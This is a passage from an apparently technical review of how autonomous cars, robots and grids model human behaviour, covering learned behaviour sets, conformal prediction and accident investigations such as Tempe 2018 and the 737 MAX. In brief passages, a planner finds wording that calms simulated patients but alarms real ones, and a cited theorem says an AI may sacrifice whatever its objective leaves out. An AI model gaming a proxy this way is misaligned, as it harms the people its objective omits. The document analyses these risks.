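Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, recorded ten people making 1,000 lane changes in a driving simulator, on a two-lane road with up to three other cars. Their program searches for the two boundary curves that enclose the least area while keeping a chosen share of the recorded paths between them. The region between the curves is the learned set. They then counted how many test paths stayed inside each learned set, and compared its size with that of a generic set that depends only on the car's current speed.

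| Recorded paths the set must keep | Lane keeping: test paths inside | Lane keeping: smaller than generic set by | Lane changing: test paths inside | Lane changing: smaller than generic set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 64% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% | 91% | 48% | 75% |

Even the set that kept every recorded lane change missed 16 percent of the test paths, and it was only 11 percent smaller than the generic set. Dropping a tenth of the recordings made it much smaller, but then it missed 32 percent of the test paths instead of the 10 percent one might expect. The program is designed to find the smallest set, so it probably fits the curves too closely to the recordings it keeps, and a driver who steers slightly wider falls outside the set. The method also relies on another program to determine whether the driver intends to change lanes.

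Physical limits alone are enough for short predictions. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues describe Volvo's City Safety system, which at speeds below 35 miles per hour calculates everywhere the car could be in the next half second and checks whether a detected object is in that area. At higher speeds the area becomes so large that the system would interfere with ordinary driving.

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used recordings of pedestrians at a large junction with traffic lights in Tianjin, China. They sorted the recordings into modes, such as crossing to the left, crossing straight ahead and crossing illegally. Their program predicts the set of places a pedestrian could be up to nine seconds later, using only recordings in the same mode. A baseline uses every recording that started nearby. For a pedestrian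 about to cross to the right, the program's set was about a fifth of the size of the baseline's.

For predictions more than a few seconds ahead, the smaller sets contained the pedestrian's true position about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent for the baseline's sets. If a car passes ten pedestrians and the misses are independent, all ten stay inside the smaller sets 39 percent of the time.

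This result is especially useful because Söderlund and colleagues also prove that the computed set contains every position the pedestrian can reach, provided that the recordings cover the full range of movement in each mode and the program identifies the mode correctly. If all the theorem's assumptions had held, the figure would have been 100 percent, so at least one of them failed in the other 9 percent of cases. Few verification studies report how often their assumptions fail.

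The test may also have been too easy. It used only about 100 seconds of traffic, and the researchers had removed data on people moving slower than half a metre per second. This excluded people standing beside a crossing, whose first step into the road is the movement a car most needs to anticipate. The labels for the crossing modes also depend on where the pedestrian went next, which a car can't observe in advance. It would need a program to predict the mode, which the researchers leave to future work.

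### A set that grows when a driver surprises the car

A car can also start with a narrow set of assumed actions and widen it as it observes a particular driver. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, start by assuming that the other driver will change speed at no more than 0.2 m/s², a limit they know is too low. Whenever the driver does something outside the set, the program enlarges the set to include that action.

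The car then makes two plans that share their first 0.4 seconds. The first assumes the other driver will follow the most likely path, and the second avoids every place that driver could reach under the learned set. The car can therefore drive efficiently while keeping a cautious alternative available.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a cut-in from a collection of American motorway recordings. A driver moves one lane to the right, pauses, then abruptly moves right again as the automated car arrives. The researchers ran the scene 33 times per method, with different starting distances.

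| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance to another car | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans, likely path only | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Two plans, worst-case set | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Two plans, learned set | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |
| One plan, learned set | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |

With two plans, the learned set recovered nearly all the speed lost with the worst-case set. Learning the set was not enough alone, since an earlier method with the same learning rule but only one plan was the slowest of the four (last row). Some of the over-caution that people blame on wide behaviour sets may therefore come from using a single plan for two purposes.

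The safety evidence is weaker. There were no collisions in 33 runs, but that is consistent with a real collision rate of up to about 9 percent, and all the runs used the same cut-in. The "worst-case" set allowed accelerations of only 3 m/s² in either direction, whereas the earlier examples of safe following distances assumed that a car ahead might brake at 8 m/s².

The proof also holds only for behavior within the learned set. It requires that the driver do nothing new for longer than the planning horizon, which was four seconds in these tests. If a driver has been steady for a minute and then brakes hard, the braking is outside the set when the guarantee matters. The car will enlarge the set at once, but that may be too late.

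### Estimating how far to trust the model

The learned set in that study can only grow. In an earlier approach, a robot's caution rises and falls with how well its model has been predicting a person. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a standard model of a "noisily rational" person, who usually does what serves her goal but sometimes doesn't:

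P(action u) = exp(β·Q(u)) / sum over all possible actions u′ of exp(β·Q(u′))

Q(u) measures how well an action u serves the goal. For a woman walking to a door, it could be minus the total distance she would walk to the door if u were her next step. The number β sets how strongly she prefers better actions. She picks at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is large.

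Suppose she can take a one-metre step straight towards a distant door, at 45 degrees to one side, or directly backwards. The diagonal step adds about 0.3 metres to her walk and the backward step adds two metres. The table uses the two fixed values of β that Fisac and colleagues tested.

| Next step | Extra distance | Chance if β = 10 | Chance if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 m | 95% | 35% |
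| To one side | 0.3 m | 5% | 34% |
| Backwards | 2 m | 2 in a billion | 31% |

Psychologists usually read β as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of the robot's confidence in its own model. A woman who sensibly steps around spilled coffee looks irrational to a robot that can't detect the spill.

The robot updates its confidence after each step with Bayes' rule:

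new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(observed step, given β)

If the robot starts out considering the two values equally likely and the woman steps to one side, its belief in the low value rises to 88 percent. After a second sideways step it reaches 98 percent. If her first step had been straight ahead, its belief in the high value would have risen only to 73 percent, so in this example an unexpected step shifts the robot's belief more than an expected one. The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, so its confidence can recover.

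Sixteen people each walked three routes while cameras recorded them, and the researchers replayed the 48 walks to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same room. When people walked straight to a goal included in the robot's model, the adaptive method did about as well as either fixed value. When they walked around a coffee spill that the model didn't include, the adaptive method kept a greater distance and finished sooner. When they headed for a goal that the model didn't include, the distances were similar, but the adaptive method finished several seconds sooner.

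These results support adjusting confidence during operation. But they can't test the model's assumption that people don't react to the robot, because the walkers were recorded and the quadcopter was simulated.

The certificate is also weaker than the phrase "probabilistically safe" suggests. The planner rejects any point where the chance of a collision is above 1 percent, and it treats the highest chance at any single moment as the risk of the whole flight. If a flight had ten moments that each carried an independent 1 percent chance of collision, the real risk would be nearly 10 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on the robot replanning as the risk changes.

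A low-confidence prediction can even make a robot less cautious. The room in their example is 3.66 metres square, and a collision means that the quadcopter comes within a 30-centimetre square around the person. If the robot had no information about where she was, its prediction would be spread evenly over the room, and the chance of a collision at any given position would be about 0.7 percent. That is below the 1 percent limit, so the planner could send the quadcopter anywhere. Allowing for the quadcopter's steering errors would raise the figure, but a larger room would lower it. A behaviour set that contained the whole room would have kept the robot on the ground.

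In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several people at once. They note that earlier demonstrations involved at most two people and a slow robot, because the program had to go through every position a person could occupy. Their version follows many random samples of each person's future in parallel on a graphics processor. It runs about 300 times faster than the same calculation on an ordinary processor and makes 125 predictions a second. It also learns β and the person's goal together, so it can represent someone who walks purposefully to the checkout but wanders among the shelves. They tested it on a real robot moving among several people. One of their planners adds a large penalty when the chance of a collision at some moment reaches 10 percent, which helps the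 robot move sensibly among people but does not prove that it will never hit one.

### Turning past errors into a region

Conformal prediction gives a stated success rate without any theory of why people move as they do. It needs a program, however crude, that predicts people's paths, and a set of recordings that the program hasn't seen.

Suppose researchers have 99 such recordings. For each one, they measure the largest distance between the predicted path and the path the person took. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th as a radius. The claim is that the next person will stay within that radius of her predicted path with at least 90 percent probability.

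The reason is simple. With the next person there are 100 errors, and if nothing distinguishes her from the others, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 percent. In general, for N recordings and a permitted miss rate α, the radius is the error with rank

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The argument works even if the predictions are poor, because poor predictions produce a larger radius. But it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the recordings and the new case would not change their joint probability.

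A low miss rate requires many recordings. If k is larger than N, the method can give only an infinite radius, so a miss rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 recordings, and one in a million requires at least 999,999. An engineer who recorded the load on her network once a night would need about 2,700 years to collect that many.

The same reasoning applies to the limits in traffic rules. Suppose engineers set the limit B, the hardest braking they assume of the car in front, to the hardest braking in 1,000 recorded stops. The chance that the next stop exceeds it is up to 1 in 1,001. A car that follows others through 20 stops a day might meet harder braking about once every 50 days. Most of those stops would end safely because the gap is often longer than the minimum, but the proof wouldn't cover them. Recorded traffic can show that a proposed limit is too low, but engineers need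 an additional reason, such as the grip of tyres on a dry road, to show that it is high enough for very rare events.

The stated success rate is also an average over everyone. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, a 90 percent region could contain every adult and no children. Separate regions for children would solve this only if the car can recognise children and the researchers have enough recordings of them.

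Omissions are harder to record than movements. The makers of an insulin pump might assume that a patient announces at least 95 percent of her meals, which allows about one missed entry a week if she eats three times a day. The pump's log contains only the meals she entered, so researchers have to ask her about the others or infer them from unexplained rises in glucose. She may well forget to report them too, and illness or a blocked tube can also raise glucose.

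### When the robot changes what people do

Exchangeability fails if the robot's plan affects how people behave. For example, recordings of pedestrians who crossed in front of a slow car don't represent pedestrians who see the car accelerate. The car's plan depends on the radius, the pedestrians' behaviour depends on the plan, and the correct radius depends on the pedestrians' behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this circular dependence a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*.

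One experiment used a simulated pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and a prediction program that ignored this reaction. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calculated once and meant to contain the pedestrian's true path 90 percent of the time, almost never did. Recalculating the radius after each change of plan also failed at first, because each new radius was based on the pedestrian's response to the previous plan. These failures to meet the 90 percent target didn't necessarily mean collisions, since the pedestrian was stepping away from the car.

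Their repair adds a margin before each change:

new radius = radius measured under the old plan + L × size of the change in plan

L is the most that people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the robot's plan. The robot starts with a very large radius, collects data, and then shrinks the radius in steps small enough for the margin to cover any reaction. In the pedestrian simulation, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and the region kept its 90 percent coverage throughout.

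In a second simulation, with a quadcopter flying among five others, the starting radius was eight metres and the first measurement gave 1.31. The method then set the radius to a weighted average of the two, (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres, and reduced it to about one metre over the following rounds. The 0.6 represents how strongly a change in the radius affects the others' behaviour. The proof that the radius settles requires this value to be below one third, so it doesn't cover this test, although the radius did settle. The separate guarantee for each round requires only a value below one.

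The repair needs a starting radius that is already safe and a value for L, and data from the robot's first days can't supply either. A safe starting radius is a worst-case bound of the kind that conformal prediction was supposed to replace. People's reactions can also change abruptly, as when a pedestrian waits for a car at 21 km/h but steps out in front of one at 20, and no finite L covers such a jump. Nobody has yet tested the method on real pedestrians.

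In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) instead recalibrate repeatedly and smooth the changes so that the robot and its neighbours can settle into a stable pattern. They tested this on simulated vehicles that plan around one another. In the table, a miss means a vehicle was outside its predicted region, and a success means the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

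| Method | Two vehicles: misses (limit 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: misses (limit 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The same calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, but missed four times as often as allowed with three. An engineer therefore can't correct for people's reactions by adding a fixed safety margin, because she doesn't know in advance whether the calibration will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

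Repeating the calibration helped in both cases, especially when the researchers also retrained the prediction program. Repeated calibration is guaranteed to converge only if the vehicles react weakly enough to a new region that each round produces a smaller change than the last. With three vehicles and no retraining, the regions began to shift again when the researchers ran more rounds. The same could happen with people, since drivers would keep learning after the engineers finished their fourth round.

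Another repair is to simulate people's reactions before the robot moves. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning the robot's path and simulating how people would respond to it, and calculates the radius from the simulated responses. It criticises earlier work for using simulations that contain only people, because people react differently to a robot than to one another. Simulating the responses removes the need for new recordings after each change of plan, but the stated coverage then applies to simulated people.

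*CoCoNav* (August 2026) adjusts the radius while the robot drives, using both the current measurement and the accumulated error. Under stated conditions, this bounds the miss rate over a long run. The approach is sensible for changing crowds, but a limit on the long-run average still allows misses to cluster. A robot that spends nine hours in empty corridors and one hour in a crowded lobby could meet a 10 percent limit with most of its misses in the lobby.

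### Pedestrians and cars without drivers

People may treat automated cars differently from ordinary ones because nobody is in the driving seat. Söderlund and colleagues note that pedestrians often cross after making eye contact with the driver. A behaviour set based on ordinary traffic includes the effects of that eye contact, which pedestrians cannot make with a driverless car.

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed 67 people who met the car at a pedestrian crossing and a roundabout. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but generally managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. This is mildly reassuring about first encounters, but it can't show what people do after a year of meeting cars that always stop. Dalrymple and colleagues'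 warning about drivers who grow bolder around automated cars may apply to pedestrians too.

For example, engineers might correctly assume that pedestrians at a junction step out in front of one approaching car in a thousand. Once the cars prove very reliable at stopping, the rate might rise to one in a hundred, and the cars' reliability would have made the assumption false.

### How far an AI can move people

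An AI that talks to people can change their behaviour more directly than a car can. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) report experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. A short conversation with an AI that argued against the theory reduced their belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

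The experiments measured belief, not behaviour, so they don't show how much a patient's or a car owner's habits would change. They do give a reason to doubt a behaviour set based on a survey taken before the AI began talking to people. The 20 percent figure is also an average, but a verifier has to allow for people who are unusually easy to influence.

### Simulated people

If researchers can't test every message on real people, they might test messages on a model of people instead. The best-known such model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a large language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments, which include more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur was better than specialised psychological models at predicting the choices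 of people who weren't in its training data.

That is an impressive result about typical behaviour in experiments. But a verifier needs to know what people might do in rare cases, and a good average score is weak evidence that a simulator predicts this. Suppose a patient takes a double dose on one day in a hundred. A simulator that always predicts the correct dose is right 99 percent of the time and misses every dangerous day. A better simulator might give the double dose a probability of one in a thousand. That is still ten times too low, but the effect on its average score would be too small to notice among millions of ordinary choices.

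A simulator doesn't solve the problem of reactions either. Its training data come from people responding to experimenters' questions, and an AI that searches for the most effective message will tend to find messages unlike those questions. The search will also favour messages whose effectiveness the simulator overestimates. For example, a planner that needs patients to look compliant could find wording that calms the simulated patients but alarms real ones.

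A simulator is more useful for finding gaps in a behaviour set than for defining one. Engineers can run it many times and look for actions that the set excludes. If a simulated patient saves her morning tablet and takes it with the evening one, someone can ask real patients whether they ever do that, and widen the set if they do. If no simulated patient acts outside the set, the engineers still don't know whether real patients would.

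## Accident investigations: people the model misjudged or left out

Accident investigators often find that a mistaken assumption about people was one of the causes. Such assumptions failed in real use in the four cases below, which involve two automated cars, an airliner and a power grid. None of these systems had the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, so the cases test assumptions about people but not the verification method.

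The assumptions failed in three ways. Sometimes a person did something the behaviour set excluded. Sometimes the state lacked a variable, so the system could not represent the person's situation. Sometimes the model omitted the harm that occurred. Widening the behaviour set helps only with the first kind of failure.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

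The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's records. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
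|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

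The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But the software discarded an object's recorded track whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, which in effect gave that object a behaviour set with only one member.

The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is slightly too strong. The same report explains that the software could use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified the woman in this accident as one.

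A wider behaviour set would very probably have saved her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away. Within the software's own braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have started braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped in time. If the software had assumed that every object on the road could move in any direction at walking pace, the set would have included her real path, however the software classified her. A verifier would then have rejected any plan to drive past the last point at which the car could stop in time. RSS would also have required the car to stop, even though she was crossing illegally, because it still had time to do so.

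The wider set would also make the car brake for many objects that never move. Uber's engineers worried about needless emergency braking, so they programmed a one-second delay for the software to check the hazard or the operator to take over. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

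Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off in automated mode. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

Uber's design also relied on the operator to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed that she spent 34 percent of driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's failure to guard against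 automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

The complacency is the more useful finding for a verifier. A realistic behaviour set for someone who supervises an automated car has to include looking away for several seconds. Any safety argument that depends on the supervisor braking in time then fails, so the designers have to make the car brake by itself. Uber moved in this direction after the crash. It let the software brake as hard as its limits allowed even when that could only make a collision less severe, preserved an object's track when its classification changed, and made Volvo's system available in automated mode.

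A run-time monitor could also have helped by slowing the car whenever the operator looked away for more than a couple of seconds. Attention is usually hard to measure, but this car already had a camera pointed at her. Investigators later used its video to count her glances, and a program could have analysed the same video during the drive.

### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to the US Justice Department, it did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (six metres). Fortune (2024) reports that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and that she was severely injured.

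Pulling over was a fallback plan that assumed nobody was trapped under the car. If nobody is, pulling over after a side impact makes sense, because a car that stays in its lane blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it.

The car's model needed a variable for whether someone was underneath the car. Without it, a verifier would have approved the manoeuvre as long as the road beside the car was clear. Widening the behaviour set would not have helped, because the woman was pinned and any reasonable set would already have included her behaviour.

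The variable is useful only if the car can work out its value, and most sensors on a car point outwards. One possible solution comes from the methods used for pedestrians hidden behind parked vans. If a person was in front of the car and no sensor detected her leaving, the program has to allow for the possibility that she is still there, including underneath. Designers could also leave the type of collision unspecified, so that the fallback has to be safe for every type consistent with the sensor readings. If the readings fit both a side impact and a person under the wheels, the car has to stay where it is until someone has checked. The drawback is that taxis would sometimes block a lane after a minor bump.

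The taxi had already broken a rule such as "the car never hits a person" by the time it stopped, and that rule gives no basis for choosing between later actions. A specification for a fallback plan therefore has to cover what happens after the first failure. In this case, it would have been enough to add a rule that the car must not move while a person may be touching it or lying beneath it.

Much of the public detail about this crash comes from a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to Cruise's summary, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and did not find that staff had intended to mislead regulators, although staff had not pointed out the dragging in meetings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two. Cruise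 later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over the incomplete report it had filed with federal regulators. These are reasons for caution about the review's account of the company. Its account of what the car did is less doubtful, because there is video and the Justice Department describes the same sequence.

### Boeing 737 MAX: how fast a pilot corrects a fault

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose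 down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

Pilots could counter MCAS in three ways. They could pull back on the control column, which raised the nose but did not move the stabilizer back. They could press the trim switches on the column, which moved the stabilizer back, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Or they could use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor.

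NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* says Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and follow the procedure they had memorised. It used these assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts the response time assumed in federal guidelines at four seconds.

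| Pilots | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Within 4 seconds | They trim fully and, if the movement continues, disconnect the motor |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | More than 10 seconds | The pilot judged the condition "catastrophic" |
| Lion Air crew on the plane's previous flight | Pulled back after 2 to 3 seconds | They took 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem, disconnected the motor and landed safely |
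| Lion Air 610 | Pulled back within 2 seconds, trimmed after about 10 | They countered more than 20 movements but never disconnected the motor |
| Ethiopian 302 | Trimmed after about 12 seconds, and only partly | They disconnected the motor but later seem to have reconnected it |

The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in half the assumed time, so a behaviour set that limited only his reaction time would have included him. The assessment misjudged which action he would take and how completely he would correct the fault. Inexperience is not an obvious explanation, since each of the two captains who died had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

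A behaviour set that included incomplete corrections would have exposed the danger. MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and the stabilizer's full nose-down range was 4.2 degrees. If a pilot undoes 90 percent of each movement, 0.25 degrees remains each time, and the stabilizer reaches its limit after 17 repetitions. The Lion Air crew instead countered MCAS well for several minutes and failed only against its last few movements. A search like those in the insulin studies would quickly have found both patterns.

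The assessment also left out other alerts that pilots would face. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not reproduce the faulty sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The NTSB concludes that Boeing did not adequately consider how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The test pilots' responses may have been genuine, but they were responses to fewer alerts than pilots faced on the real flights. Testing them this way was the same mistake as surveying patients before they have received any reminders.

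The assumption about pilots also affected the choice of hardware. Because Boeing expected them to correct the fault quickly, it classified an unintended MCAS movement as "major", a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one only once in ten million. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two angle-of-attack sensors on each plane, so one failure is a rate of about one per million sensor-hours. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate, but that rate is acceptable for a major failure and ten times too high for a hazardous one. If the behaviour set had included a slower or less thorough pilot, Boeing would probably have had to give MCAS a second sensor.

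A 2012 simulator test had disproved the four-second limit six years before the first crash. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the Boeing employees who represented the FAA's interests and knew about the test had told the agency, though Boeing was not required to share the result.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA tried to bring pilots' behaviour closer to the assumption. It ordered that the flight manual include a description of the fault's effects and an instruction to disconnect the motor and leave it disconnected. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew disconnected it, but the stabilizer was still out of position and they had to keep pulling hard on the column. Flight recorder data suggest that they reconnected the motor about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

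Boeing says that the redesigned MCAS will turn on only if both sensors agree, will act only once in response to a false reading, and will never push harder than pilots can overcome with the column. A safety argument for this version still makes assumptions about pilots, mainly that they pull back when the nose drops, which the Lion Air captain did in less than two seconds.

### Texas, 2021: how people heated their homes

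In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the power grid in Texas and left millions of people without electricity in freezing weather. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm in its final count (Insurance Journal, 2022).

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Extreme cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by interrupted dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
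| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

The count may be too low. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites experts who think the full death toll may never be known, and a BuzzFeed News estimate that the true number was four or five times the official count, which was 151 at the time. That would be roughly 600 to 750 deaths. Some of the deaths, such as those on the roads, would probably have happened even if the power had stayed on.

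Carbon monoxide is a colourless gas that engines and burning charcoal give off. The Texas Tribune (2021) found that more than 1,400 people sought emergency care for carbon monoxide poisoning during the storm. While the power was still off, the Texas Department of State Health Services told people not to run generators indoors, leave cars running in garages or heat their homes with outdoor grills (*Health Officials Alert Public to Carbon Monoxide Dangers*, 2021).

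A world model that describes households only by the power they draw cannot represent carbon monoxide poisoning, which is therefore an omitted harm. A family that lights a charcoal grill in the living room draws nothing from the grid, just like a family that has gone to stay with relatives. The behaviour set already includes both cases, so widening it would not separate them, and neither would the value of lost load.

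Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem explains why an AI may sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. The Texas deaths show that an omitted harm can also occur without an optimiser, since the poisoning of those families didn't depend on anyone gaining from it.

Engineers could add variables for grills, generators and the air in each home, but they would have no measurements to put into them. A better specification would limit how many hours any home may go without power while the temperature is below freezing. This needs only a clock for each home and a thermometer, and it would reduce deaths from cold, carbon monoxide and house fires, as well as deaths from causes nobody had listed. A limit that protected only people with registered medical equipment would have addressed at most the 25 deaths from worsened illness, about a tenth of the total.

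Choosing the number of hours would still take some knowledge of people, such as how soon they start improvising ways to keep warm when the house gets cold. Public health officials are more likely to know this than grid engineers. In a severe shortage, there might be no switching plan that keeps every home within the limit, and the verifier would then reject them all. As in San Francisco, the rules have to cover what to do when the first goal can't be met, so the operators would need a second specification, agreed beforehand, for sharing out the cuts.

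### How often do such assumptions hold?

Each of these cases shows that an assumption about people can fail, but not how often it does, because investigators study the occasions when something went wrong. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. Even with a precise death rate, we would not know how often pedestrians had crossed away from a crosswalk in front of these cars, or how often the software or the operator had prevented a collision when they did.

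Successes are recorded much less thoroughly than failures. Uber listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had run into the test car. In one of the others, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, so the operator was paying attention. If the operator had also avoided the parked car, the event would not have been on the list.

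The flight before Lion Air 610 shows how easily a successful recovery can go unnoticed. Its crew faced the same fault on the same plane and landed safely with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The captain reported some of the warnings but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. If the next crew had also coped, few people outside the airline would have heard of either flight. Two of the three flights known to have had this fault crashed, but that fraction can't be used as the rate at which pilots fail, since we know about the safe flight only because of the crashes.

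Hindsight also makes the model look easier to fix than it was. After almost any accident, someone can name a behaviour set wide enough to include what the person did, or a variable that would have revealed the person's situation. Before the accident, that behaviour is one of thousands that designers might include, and each addition tends to make the system over-cautious. A car that braked for every unknown object might have spared the woman in Tempe but caused rear-end collisions elsewhere. Accident reports don't include the number of such collisions, or of the crashes that the existing assumptions prevented. Estimating either would require recordings of ordinary trips without accidents.
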